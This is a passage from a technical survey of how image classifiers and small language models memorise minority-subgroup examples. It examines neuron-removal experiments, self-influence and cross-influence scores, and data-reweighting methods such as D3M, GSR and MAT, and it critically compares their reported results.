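The percentages are larger for the minority groups, but they don't rise steadily as more channels are removed, and some represent only two or three images. In every row, the number of correct predictions changed more for landbirds on land than for the two minority groups combined. These channels therefore can't be storing only minority examples.

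The comparison with test images is better evidence of memorisation. If a channel contributes to a general pattern, removing it should affect new images about as much as training images. Removing the three channels with the largest weights changed accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.72 points for training images but only 0.31 points for test images. But for landbirds on water, the same removal changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy, by 2.17 points against 1.63.

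The largest change, 11.96 points, corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. It was probably a fall, because replacing the same number of channels with small random weights lowered this group's accuracy by 11.80 points. A fall of that size would take the group's training accuracy from 47.8% to 35.9%, almost exactly its test accuracy of 35.7%. One would expect this if two channels held most of what the network had memorised about the group. However, You and colleagues report test results only for removing the channels with the largest weights, so accuracy on new landbirds on water might have fallen here too.

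The main difficulty is that this network had not fitted the minority examples. In training, it misclassified 96 of the 184 landbirds on water and 17 of the 56 waterbirds on land. You and colleagues define the memorisation they study as accurate prediction of minority examples during training, and they describe high training accuracy in all groups, but this network fits neither description. Judging by the gap between training and test accuracy, it had memorised about 29 of the 240 minority images. It also did much worse than their other ERM networks on Waterbirds, which had a worst-group test accuracy of 64.0%.

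They also contradict themselves about the accuracy figures, stating in one place that the figures for this experiment come from the training set and in another that every accuracy in the paper comes from the test set. The first is probably right, because the training groups contain 184 and 56 examples, and 47.83% and 69.64% are 88 out of 184 and 39 out of 56, rounded to two decimal places.

Even without memorisation, removing channels could affect the minority more. A group with a training accuracy near 50% is likely to have many images close to the boundary between the two classes, where a small disturbance can change the prediction. Most images in a group with 97% accuracy are probably further from the boundary. You et al. also replaced the selected channels with random weights or added noise to them, but both experiments disturbed the same channels. Disturbing randomly chosen channels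 would show how much of the difference between groups comes from sensitivity to disturbance in general.

The CelebA results are less affected by chance because the dataset's smallest group is much larger. Removing one channel changed training accuracy by 10.24 points for blond men, or about 142 images, and by 0.26, 2.64 and 4.85 points for the other three groups. When You and colleagues searched the Waterbirds network one layer at a time, they found the channels that most affected the minority spread over several early layers rather than concentrated near the output.

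### Counting the neurons behind one prediction

The experiments on channels treat each group as a whole. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, developed a search that works on one example at a time. It counts how many neurons they must remove before the network misclassifies the example. (In convolutional layers, they remove whole channels but still call them neurons.) At each step, the search chooses neuron $j$ in layer $l$ by

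$$\arg\max_{l,j}\left[\nabla_{\theta_l}\left(\ell(\bar f(x_i),y_i)-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell(\bar f(x_k),y_k)\right)\right]_j$$

The first loss is for the example under study, and the second is the average over a random batch of training examples. Subtracting the second favours neurons that matter to this example but not to the rest of the data. The search sets the chosen neuron's output to zero, recomputes the gradients and repeats this until the prediction changes. The bar over $f$ means the output is averaged over five copies of the image, each with different random noise. Without the noise, the search could change the prediction through the tiny, meaningless changes that can fool a network about almost any image. Maini and colleagues also averaged the counts over 30 training runs.

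In a test on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images mislabelled, the search had to remove 5.1 neurons on average to change the prediction for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The network was also about 10 percentage points more accurate on the remaining training data after the removals for a mislabelled image than after those for a correctly labelled one. It had therefore fitted the wrong labels using few neurons, which had little effect on its other predictions. These neurons were spread over many layers.

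Memorisation often did not depend on any single layer. Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its initial weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, keeping the rest of the network fixed. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never seen them. When they instead left out correctly labelled but atypical images, the same was true of every layer, so locating the memorisation of these images would be even harder. This matters for subgroups because most minority examples presumably have correct labels, whereas the counts of 5.1 and 15.7 come from a comparison with wrong labels.

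Nanfack and Belilovsky applied the search to a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, using 100 images of blond men and 100 images from the other groups. Predictions for blond men generally changed after fewer removals. These removals also had less effect on the network's worst-group accuracy in training than those for other images. Both results resemble those for mislabelled images, and the researchers conclude that the network was memorising the minority.

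The number of neurons removed may partly measure the network's confidence. If each removal reduced an image's margin by the same amount, an image with a third of the margin would need a third as many removals, whether or not the network had memorised it. Networks tend to be less confident about minority examples, so their counts would probably be lower even without memorisation. The difference in side effects could have the same cause, because removing fewer neurons does less damage. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of neurons for every image.

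The random batch also affects the result. Only about one CelebA training image in 117 shows a blond man, so a typical batch contains very few. The search can therefore remove a neuron that the network uses for all blond men while barely changing the average loss on the batch. For a majority image, the search has to avoid neurons that many images in the batch share. As a result, a pattern that the network had properly learned for blond men could look like memorisation in this test.

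Nanfack and Belilovsky recognised that finding fewer removals alongside a large gap between training and test accuracy does not show that one causes the other. They therefore removed the neurons found for each of the 100 blond men and measured worst-group accuracy on the test set, which rose in about 75% of cases. The search had chosen neurons whose removal makes the network misclassify a blond man, yet removing them usually made the network more accurate on new members of its worst group.

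But removing other neurons might have had the same effect. The network's worst-group test accuracy was about 45%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so reversing a random 10% of its predictions for that group would raise accuracy to 46%. Removing neurons could also make the network more likely to predict "blond" for everyone, which would raise accuracy on blond men but lower it on people who aren't blond. Repeating the experiment with the neurons found for the other 100 images, or with randomly chosen neurons, would show whether the improvement is specific to memorised minority examples.

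### A planted minority in language models

In real datasets, it is hard to know whether a network could have learned a general rule that covers the minority examples. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *TRAP* by using minority examples that a model can only memorise. Their training data were fictional job applications. For most applications, the task was to extract the applicant's contact details from the text. For the rest, it was to give the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text.

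Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, on 2,000 examples, of which the minority made up 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. They used three random seeds and, as a control, trained the same models on the minority examples alone. To measure memorisation, they trained one model on each half of the data and compared the log-probabilities that the two models assigned to a secret number in one of the halves. This measure resembles the loss version of self-influence, except that the comparison model lacks half the data rather than one example.

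When minority examples made up 1% of the mixture (20 examples), the models memorised them much more strongly than when they trained on them alone. This happened because the researchers kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss. With the minority alone, that version came after one pass through the data, because there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, learning the majority task kept lowering the validation loss for about ten passes, so the model saw the 20 minority examples about ten times. At shares of 5% and 10%, there was little difference in memorisation between the mixture and the minority alone.

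The size of the effect is uncertain. For Pythia-70M at 1%, the trained model gave the secret numbers a probability 99, 2,459 or 8,671 times as high as the comparison model did, depending on the seed. Scores that only rank training secrets against new ones were near their maximum both with and without the majority, so they showed no difference.

In a further experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues separated rarity from difficulty. They kept the minority at 1% but replaced the favourite number with a code determined by details in the application. When the rule was a simple lookup table, the models learned it, and memorisation stayed close to chance. When the rule was too complicated for them to learn, they memorised the codes. The models therefore memorised rare examples only when they could not learn a rule to predict them.

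This fits the account in which networks memorise whatever their general patterns don't explain. But the experiment contains no shortcut, and the majority examples don't push the model towards a wrong answer for the minority. A waterbird on land is more like the learnable code, because the network can use what it learns about waterbirds on water to classify it. The important question for subgroups is whether a shortcut makes such an example behave like a random number, and this design could test that.

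The effect also depended on the model and the task. In similar mixtures with medical cases as the minority, tested with one seed, Pythia-160M had a probability ratio of 4,417 for a 1% minority, compared with 5.1 when it was trained on the same 20 cases alone. With an unlearnable majority, training stopped after three or four passes and the ratio stayed near 1. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no such effect in Pythia-1B or Llama-3.1-8B, which mastered the majority task within one or two passes. A large model may therefore have less time to memorise a rare minority if training stops as soon as the overall loss stops improving.

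### Diffusion models memorise common examples first

In contrast, research on image generators suggests that they memorise common examples before rare ones. Diffusion models learn to generate data by removing noise step by step, and they sometimes reproduce a training example. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models memorise rare or common examples first.

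They began with artificial strings built by a hierarchy of rules, some of which they used much more often than others. The training set contained 20,000 different strings out of more than six billion possible ones, so duplicates could not explain the results. At intervals during training, they generated 100,000 strings and noted when each training string first appeared. On average, strings built from common parts appeared earlier than those built from rare parts.

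Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 10,000 photographs from CelebA. They used 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, to estimate how common each photograph's combination of attributes was. This model also reproduced photographs with common combinations earlier than those with rare ones. A second experiment with 1,000 photographs gave the same result, and by the end of it 98% of the images the model generated were memorised.

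These results count against a general rule that networks memorise rare examples first, but they don't contradict the evidence from classifiers. A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives minority examples the wrong label, so they have high loss and large gradients. The diffusion models had no labels to fit and no shortcut that failed on the rare images. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers learn general patterns first and memorise outliers later. They leave open whether language models that predict the next token favour common examples as diffusion models do.

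The measures also differ. An example can be easy to reproduce and still have low self-influence, as Meeus and colleagues found for text with near-duplicates. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of images with common features. Measuring when a training image first appears in a model's output also favours these images, because a model that often generates common features has more chances to happen to reproduce an image made of them. A rare image that is memorised later could still have higher self-influence than a common one after enough training.

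### Wrong labels, hard examples and the direction of cause

Label noise could produce many of the same results in classifiers, particularly when a small group sits next to a large one. Suppose a dataset has 60,000 dark-haired men and 1,000 blond men, and annotators mislabel 1% of each group as the other. The men labelled blond would then include 600 dark-haired men and 990 blond men, so about 38% of those labels would be wrong, compared with 0.02% of the labels for dark-haired men. A network would need few neurons to fit the mislabelled examples, and those examples would have high self-influence, even if the network had learned to recognise blond men well.

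Checking the labels of the 100 blond men in the neuron search would be a simple test of this. Waterbirds is less exposed to the problem because its images are composites. If the choice of background did not depend on the bird, the waterbirds on land should be about as hard to recognise, and as often mislabelled, as those on water. The two groups could still differ by chance, since there are only 56 images of waterbirds on land. Pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds and comparing its scores would remove these differences.

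In other datasets, researchers would have to match minority and majority examples for difficulty. They can't use held-out accuracy from the same training set, because it determines the memorisation score of any example that the network fits. They could instead measure difficulty with a network trained on equal numbers from each group. If minority examples still had higher memorisation scores than equally difficult majority examples, the imbalance in the training data would be a more likely explanation than the images.

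Matching would still not show that memorisation lowers test accuracy, because errors caused by a shortcut can make a model memorise minority examples, as Bombari and Mondelli's formula implies. Removing neurons from a trained network is only a partial test of cause. In the Waterbirds experiment by You and colleagues, removing up to three of the channels with the largest weights changed test accuracy in the minority groups by at most 2.5 points, so anything those channels had memorised had little effect on new images. But Bayat and colleagues argue that memorisation is harmful during training, because it removes the pressure to learn the core feature. Deleting memorised details afterwards can't supply a feature the network never learned, so testing their explanation requires limiting memorisation during training.

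## Using influence scores to find the examples that matter

Influence scores are useful whether or not memorisation causes poor subgroup accuracy. Researchers can rank training examples by self-influence to find likely minority examples in data without group labels. They can also use cross-influence to find training examples that raise a group's error, then remove those examples or give them less weight.

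### Ranking examples by self-influence

*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) starts from an analogy with mislabelled examples, which have high self-influence because the rest of the data doesn't support their labels. A minority example also contradicts the pattern that the network relies on, so its self-influence should be high too, and ranking examples by self-influence should place it near the top.

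They tested this on Waterbirds and three other image datasets, each with a strong shortcut. In Coloured MNIST, each digit usually has its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10-C), each class of photograph usually has its own kind of distortion, such as fog or snow. Biased FFHQ is a set of faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men. On each dataset, they selected as many top-scoring examples as there were minority examples and measured precision, the share of the selection that belonged to the minority.

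Precision was mostly below 25%, so at least three-quarters of a typical selection came from the majority. This is still better than chance, since a random selection from Waterbirds would be 5% minority.

Jung and colleagues attribute this to core features. A seagull in a desert still looks like a seagull, and the network has partly learned what seagulls look like from the many photographs taken at sea. The rest of the data therefore partly supports the seagull's label, but it wouldn't support a wrong one.

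The estimator may also be inaccurate. As the ridge example showed, an influence function gives values close to zero to examples that a model fits almost perfectly, even when their true self-influence is high. Both explanations predict the fall in precision on CIFAR-10-C as training continued. Memorisation scores from retrained networks would show which explanation is right.

Bayat and colleagues found higher self-influence in the minority groups of Waterbirds, but high scores can still identify minority images with low precision because the majority groups are 19 times as large. Suppose that 30% of the minority images and 4% of the majority images score above some threshold. Then 72 of the 240 minority images and 182 of the 4,555 majority images are above it, so only 28% of the images above the threshold belong to the minority.

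### Scoring a deliberately biased network

To improve precision, Jung and colleagues compute the scores from a network that relies on the shortcut as heavily as possible. They stop training early, before the network has learned much about the core feature, and they replace the usual loss with generalised cross-entropy:

$$\ell_q=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q=0.7$, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example with $p=0.9$ but only 0.20 for one with $p=0.1$. Examples that contradict the shortcut therefore have less effect on the network.

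The full method has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18, a small image network, for five passes through the data with generalised cross-entropy.
2. Estimate each training example's self-influence with an influence function, using only the last layer.
3. Take the 100 highest-scoring examples in each class.
4. Repeat this with two more random initialisations and keep only the examples that all three runs selected. Jung and colleagues call these the pivotal set.
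5. Take a network that has already finished training and fine-tune all its layers for 100 steps.

The fine-tuning loss is $L_{\text{pivotal}}+0.1\,L_{\text{rest}}$, where each term is an average and the second is computed on a random sample of the remaining data. The pivotal set has ten times as much weight as everything else combined. The method therefore gives high-scoring examples more influence on the network, whereas a method for reducing memorisation would try to limit their influence.

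Keeping only the images that all three runs select removes many false detections. On CIFAR-10-C with a 1% minority, one run selected 1,000 images, of which 25% were minority. The three runs agreed on an average of 267 images, of which 68% were minority. Requiring agreement therefore discarded about nine in ten of the selected majority images but only about a quarter of the selected minority images.

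For Waterbirds, 64% of the pivotal set came from minority subgroups. The highest share possible in any single run was 78%, because the method takes 100 images from each class and the dataset has only 56 waterbirds on land.

Generalised cross-entropy gave higher precision than ordinary cross-entropy in eight of nine settings in a comparison reported by Jung and colleagues, who say the networks were trained for five passes in both cases. On Coloured MNIST with a 0.5% minority, precision rose from 32% to 92%. The exception was CIFAR-10-C with a 0.5% minority, where it fell from 63% to 38%.

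We can learn little about memorisation from these scores. After five passes, the network still misclassifies many minority examples, so a high score mostly reflects a large error, which suggests that the example contradicts the shortcut. The faces in Biased FFHQ fit this interpretation. Boys and very elderly women had high scores, while elderly women who looked younger had lower ones. The method's success is therefore evidence that networks learn the shortcut first, but not that they later memorise the exceptions.

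### Results of the fine-tuning

The table compares the accuracy of networks trained by ERM with that of the same networks after fine-tuning. Accuracy is measured on the worst group in Waterbirds, the minority in Biased FFHQ, and a test set without the shortcut in the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Minority share of training data | Minority share of pivotal set | ERM | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
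| Waterbirds | 5% | 64% | 68.74% | 87.64% |
| Biased FFHQ | 0.5% | 66% | 53.53% | 56.00% |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.5% | 68% | 71.76% | 75.87% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 1% | 68% | 24.91% | 33.47% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 97% | 40.24% | 49.30% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 30% | 99.9% | 65.64% | 65.61% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 90% (unbiased) | – | 76.03% | 73.57% |

Waterbirds gained 19 points and Biased FFHQ gained 2.5, although their pivotal sets were about equally pure. Finding the minority examples is evidently not enough to make a network accurate on that group. One possible reason for the difference is that networks for Waterbirds normally start from extensive pretraining, so they may already recognise birds well and only need to rely more on that ability. If a network has not learned the core feature, a few hundred examples may not be enough to teach it.

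On Waterbirds, the choice of starting network made little difference to the final accuracy. Jung and colleagues also fine-tuned networks from three earlier methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, which raised their worst-group accuracies from 74.7–77.6% to 87.1–89.7%. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with ERM alone, but they used group labels in the validation set to tune it. The fine-tuning method's advantage is therefore that it reaches this level without group labels.

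The last row of the table covers a case with no shortcut to correct. CIFAR-10-C has ten kinds of distortion, so a 90% "minority" means that distortion and class are unrelated. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points because it gave most of the weight to a small and unrepresentative set of images. The three earlier methods did worse, with accuracies of 63% to 67%.

Taking 2,000 images per class instead of 100 removed the loss and gave an accuracy of 76.14%. But this is nearly half of the training data, and choosing the right number requires knowing how strong the shortcut is.

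The method can also lower average accuracy. On CivilComments, Jung and colleagues applied it to a network trained with Just Train Twice. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 78.5%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 86.9%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose by 3.4 points and average accuracy barely changed.

Jung and colleagues also tried other ways of computing the scores, starting from the strongest of the earlier methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.7% with generalised cross-entropy, 88.7% with ordinary cross-entropy and 90.4% with TracIn. With Arnoldi, a faster approximation to influence functions, it was 71.1%, lower than the 74.7% before fine-tuning. They describe Arnoldi's performance as comparable, which is true for Biased FFHQ but not for Waterbirds.

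### Tracing a group's errors to training examples

Cross-influence, unlike self-influence, can show whether an example helps or harms the rest of its group. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) illustrates this with a handwritten 4 that a network misclassified as a 2. Among the ten training images with the most influence on this prediction, six were 2s of a similar shape, which raised the loss on the misclassified digit, and three were 4s, which lowered it.

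Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, extend this from one prediction to a whole group. They choose the training data to minimise the model's loss on its worst group. D3M needs group labels for a validation set but not for the training set.

First, TRAK estimates the effect of every training example on every validation example, using 100 trained networks. Averaging over the validation examples in group $g$ gives $\tau_g(i)$, the effect of training example $i$ on that group. A positive value means that the example makes the model more confident in the group's correct labels. D3M then combines the groups into one score for each training example, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss $\ell_g$:

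$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_g(i)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

Finally, D3M removes every example with a negative score and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose a minority group has a loss of 2 and a majority group has a loss of 0.2, which gives them weights of 0.86 and 0.14. If a photograph of a duck on a lake has an effect of +0.5 on the majority and −0.2 on the minority, its score is −0.10, so D3M removes it. If its effect on the minority is only −0.05, the score is +0.03 and the photograph stays. D3M can therefore distinguish majority images that harm the minority a lot from those that harm it little.

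This makes D3M less wasteful than discarding majority images at random. Jain and colleagues tested it on a version of CelebA with 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority images, where the task is to tell young people from old ones. Removing about 10,000 images with D3M gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 68.5% for balancing the groups, which requires discarding 30,000.

Many of the removed images came from recognisable categories, such as "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with stubble, and many had wrong labels. Excluding the five most harmful categories entirely raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. Some of D3M's benefit on this dataset may therefore come from removing mislabelled images. This is further evidence that label noise contributes to poor subgroup accuracy, at least when the label is as subjective as whether someone is young.

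A variant called Auto-D3M doesn't use group labels. Within each class, it splits the validation examples by which training data they depend on, using the main direction of variation in the TRAK estimates, and treats the two sides as groups. On the age task it did as well as D3M, with a worst-group accuracy of 76.0%. It needed some human help on MultiNLI, where the researchers inspected several directions and chose the one that separated sentences with negation from those without.

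Auto-D3M also found plausible groups in ImageNet, such as tench (a kind of fish) photographed with and without people. For red wolves with red coats, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 39.3%, or to 52.4% when people assigned the validation images to groups. These figures come from only 50 test images per class. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, the conference version of the paper by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, reports that accuracy over all of ImageNet changed by less than 0.3 points.

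Earlier work used cross-influence to reduce differences in how a model treats demographic groups. In *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues estimate how much each training example adds to the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. They then adjust the model's parameters to approximate removing the examples that add most to it, without retraining. On CivilComments, this reduced the gap from 0.17 to 0.03. But equal rates of positive predictions don't guarantee equal accuracy, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the model became more accurate on its worst group.

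### Reweighting the data

Removal is a crude correction because it treats an example as either entirely useful or entirely harmful. The method that Qiao and colleagues call group-robust sample reweighting (GSR) gives each example a weight $w_i$ instead. It looks for the weights that minimise the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_w\;\max_g\;L_g\bigl(\hat\theta(w)\bigr),\qquad \hat\theta(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta;z_i)$$

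The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ in a separate target set with group labels. Changing the weights changes the trained model, so solving this directly would require retraining the network repeatedly.

GSR avoids this by retraining only the last layer. It holds out part of the training data, for example 10%, and trains the network on the rest by ERM. It then fixes the earlier layers and trains the last layer on the held-out data. An influence function estimates how a small change in each held-out example's weight would affect the loss on each group in the target set. GSR uses these estimates to adjust the example weights, with more emphasis on groups with high loss, then retrains the last layer and repeats the cycle.

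Setting some data aside is essential because the network can memorise its training examples. If its earlier layers had already fitted the examples set aside, reweighting those examples would make little difference to the last layer.

GSR needs group labels only for the validation set, which it splits in half. It uses one half as the target set and the other to choose the final model. Using the same examples for both purposes led to overfitting, even though the model never trains on the target set directly.

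The table gives the worst-group accuracy of each method next to the ERM result from the same paper.

| Dataset | ERM (Jain) | D3M | Auto-D3M | ERM (Qiao) | GSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 65.9% | 78.5% |
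| CivilComments | – | – | – | 55.6% | 71.7% |

All the gains are large, but the two papers' results aren't directly comparable. Jain and colleagues used a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the usual ResNet-50, on the image datasets. Their baselines also look weak, with Just Train Twice reaching 63.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.6% in tests by Idrissi and colleagues. The gain from 57.9% to 87.2% is better evidence for D3M, because both figures come from the same kind of network.

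The group labels contribute a lot to these results. As Jain and colleagues point out, the Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. If GSR sets aside 10% of the training images, it has about six waterbirds on land to reweight and about 66 in its target set to guide the weights. Someone with a new dataset might benefit more from labelling a few dozen minority examples than from using a better influence estimator.

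The estimator still matters. When Qiao and colleagues ran a version of GSR that compared gradients directly and ignored the curvature of the loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.5%, and the average over the four datasets fell from 82.5% to 79.4%. Retraining only the last layer on a group-balanced validation set averaged 81.5%, so GSR beat this simpler method only when it used the influence function.

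Qiao and colleagues also tested GSR after making up to 40% of the labels wrong in the data they had set aside. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. GSR assigned high weights to correctly labelled minority images and weights close to zero to almost all the mislabelled ones. This supports the suggestion by Usynin and colleagues that cross-influence can separate useful examples from mislabelled ones.

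The cost of GSR is lower average accuracy. It also can't improve the network's features, since it changes only the last layer.

### The influence of groups of examples

D3M may remove thousands of examples at once, but it scores each one separately. The standard way to estimate the effect of removing a group is to add up the separate estimates, which ignores any overlap between the examples. In Koh and colleagues' tests, the sums were generally too small, except for groups whose removal lowers the test loss. Those are the groups D3M is meant to find.

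Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, explain the difference by adding a term for each pair of examples. Their estimate of the change in loss from removing a set $S$ has the form

$$\Delta(S)\approx\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\frac12\sum_{i,j\in S}c_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the usual estimate for example $i$, and $c_{ij}$ measures how similarly examples $i$ and $j$ affect the loss. $c_{ij}$ is normally positive for similar examples with the same label. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so the second term matters more for larger groups.

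Suppose that removing any one of a set of similar harmful images lowers the minority's loss by 0.01, and that $c_{ij}$ is 0.0002 for every pair:

| Images removed | Sum of separate effects | Pairwise term | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.10 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| 50 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 100 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |

The simple sum predicts that removing 100 harmful images is twice as good as removing 50, but with the pairwise term included, removing 100 has no benefit. This could be why Jain and colleagues found that removing every example with a negative score removes slightly too many. Removing 50 helpful images would raise the loss by 0.75, not the 0.50 that the sum predicts. Adding up separate effects therefore overstates the benefit of removing harmful examples and understates the damage from removing helpful ones.

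Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. In all six, the pairwise term improved the ranking of groups. They also show that similar examples with different labels are worth more together than separately. A waterbird and a landbird in the same bamboo forest could be such a pair, since the model can't tell them apart by the background.

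Because of masking, ranking individual examples can also miss the most influential group. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes a linear regression in which the pair with the largest joint effect was two neighbouring points in an unusual position, not the two points with the largest separate effects. A cross-influence ranking could overlook a small cluster of similar minority images in the same way.

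Koh and colleagues note that estimating influence on test loss takes only one calculation per training example, because a group's estimated influence is the sum of its members' estimates. A group's influence on its own loss can't be found by adding individual estimates, so each group needs a separate calculation. Measuring how much a model depends on all 56 waterbirds on land therefore requires a calculation for the whole set.

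The evidence for large groups is still limited. Koh and colleagues used only logistic regression, and they constructed cases in which the predicted and actual effects of removing a group had opposite signs. On MultiNLI, they grouped sentences by the person who wrote them. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre, lower than for the groups they constructed themselves.

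Removing a group's influence from a trained network is harder than estimating it. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two ways of removing the effect of a few training examples that contained a spurious pattern. One adjusted the parameters using the group's estimated influence, and the other continued training for 70 passes without those examples. On three datasets, both left the network about as dependent on the pattern as before. D3M avoids this problem by training a new network after removing the data.

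### Deleting examples with high self-influence

The two uses of influence scores call for different actions:

| | Self-influence ranking | Cross-influence |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which examples get little support from the rest of the data? | Which examples raise or lower a group's error? |
| Group labels needed | None | A validation set, unless the method estimates the groups |
| Action taken | Give high-scoring examples more weight | Remove harmful examples or change the weights |
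| Main error | Selects mislabelled or difficult majority examples | Treats overlapping effects as separate |

Deleting examples suits a cross-influence ranking, but it would be a mistake to do the same with a self-influence ranking. In a dataset with a strong shortcut, deleting the examples with the highest self-influence to remove wrong labels or prevent memorisation can delete the minority subgroup.

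Suppose someone deletes the 240 Waterbirds images with the highest self-influence, which is as many as the minority groups contain. The result depends on how many of them belong to the minority:

| Minority share of deleted images | Minority images left | Minority share of remaining data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (random deletion) | 228 | 5.0% |
| 25% | 180 | 4.0% |
| 64% | 86 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

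Deletion does more damage when the score is better at finding minority examples. If the score found every minority example and all of them were deleted, every remaining waterbird would be on water and every remaining landbird on land. A network could then classify all its training images by the background alone, without memorising any of them or learning about the birds. Its average self-influence might well fall while its worst-group accuracy got worse.

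*Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) studied how much data a classifier of sexist text needs. It ranked training examples by EL2N, the size of the error in the network's predicted probabilities. EL2N is closely related to TracIn's last-layer score, though it is not a measure of self-influence. Deleting up to 25% of the data, starting with the hardest examples, gave about the same performance as deleting examples at random. Deleting more than 25% this way removed most of the sexist examples, which were the smaller class, and performance dropped.

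Deleting hard examples isn't always harmful, and on another dataset in the same study it worked better than random deletion. If a dataset has many wrong labels and no strong shortcut, it may be right to delete most of the examples with high scores. Checking whether each one raises or lowers the loss on held-out members of its group would help to distinguish this case from one where deletion does harm, though this again requires some group labels.

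Research on data pruning, which deletes training examples to save compute, often overlooks this risk. *DRoP* (2024) says that researchers had judged pruning methods only by average performance. It proposes setting a quota for each class based on its error rate, then deleting examples at random within the class. This gave a better balance between average and worst-class accuracy than methods that select individual examples. *RCAP* (2026) says that two newer methods, which change the selection during training, were also judged only by average performance and not by worst-group accuracy. However, a quota for each class would not protect the waterbirds on land, because they share a class with 1,057 waterbirds on water.

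## Training methods that reduce memorisation, and their results

Deleting the examples with the highest self-influence can remove the minority from the training data. Several research teams have instead kept every example and changed how the network fits them, to try to make it memorise less and learn more patterns that apply to new members of the minority.

The results of these methods depend on how many group labels each one uses. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced alongside Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training example. Many other methods need group labels only in the validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that these include methods with a reputation for needing no group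 labels, such as Just Train Twice. In the strictest setting, researchers use group labels only to measure the final accuracy.

### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues developed memorisation-aware training (MAT), which uses held-out predictions to find the examples that a network is likely to memorise and makes them harder to fit. The procedure is:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train a network on each. MAT does this with an earlier method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which flips some of the labels to make both networks rely more on the shortcut.
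2. For each example, take the logits (raw class scores) from the network that did not train on it. Divide them by a temperature $\tau$ and convert them to probabilities $p_{\text{ho}}(y'\mid x)$.
3. Calibrate these probabilities by checking how often each label is correct when the held-out prediction is $y'$.
4. Train a new network on all the data, adding the logarithms of the calibrated probabilities to its logits.
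5. Stop when worst-group accuracy on the validation set no longer improves, and use the new network without the added terms.

Steps 3 and 4 are

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\sum_{y'}p(y\mid y')\,p_{\text{ho}}(y'\mid x),\qquad L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\bigl(\operatorname{softmax}(f(x_i)+\log\bar p(\cdot\mid x_i)),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Suppose there are two classes and the calibrated probability of an example's true label is 0.1. If the margin $m$ is the true label's logit minus the other label's, the loss is $\log(1+9e^{-m})$, compared with $\log(1+e^{-m})$ under ERM. The network therefore needs a margin $\log 9$, or about 2.2, larger than under ERM to reach the same loss. If the calibrated probability is 0.9, the margin it needs is smaller by the same amount.

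Calibration keeps these shifts to a reasonable size. Bayat and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Without calibration, a temperature of 0.001 would turn a difference of 1 between two held-out logits into a shift of 1,000.

Suppose the held-out predictions on Waterbirds depend only on the background. Only 56 of the 3,554 images on land show waterbirds, so the calibrated probability of the correct label for each of those 56 is 56/3,554, or 0.016. The table shows the extra margin each group needs and its share of the total gradient on the logits. The last column assumes the network has fitted every image with the same large margin.

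| Group | Calibrated probability | Extra margin | ERM, start | MAT, start | MAT, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (3,498) | 0.984 | −4.1 | 73% | 13% | 1% |
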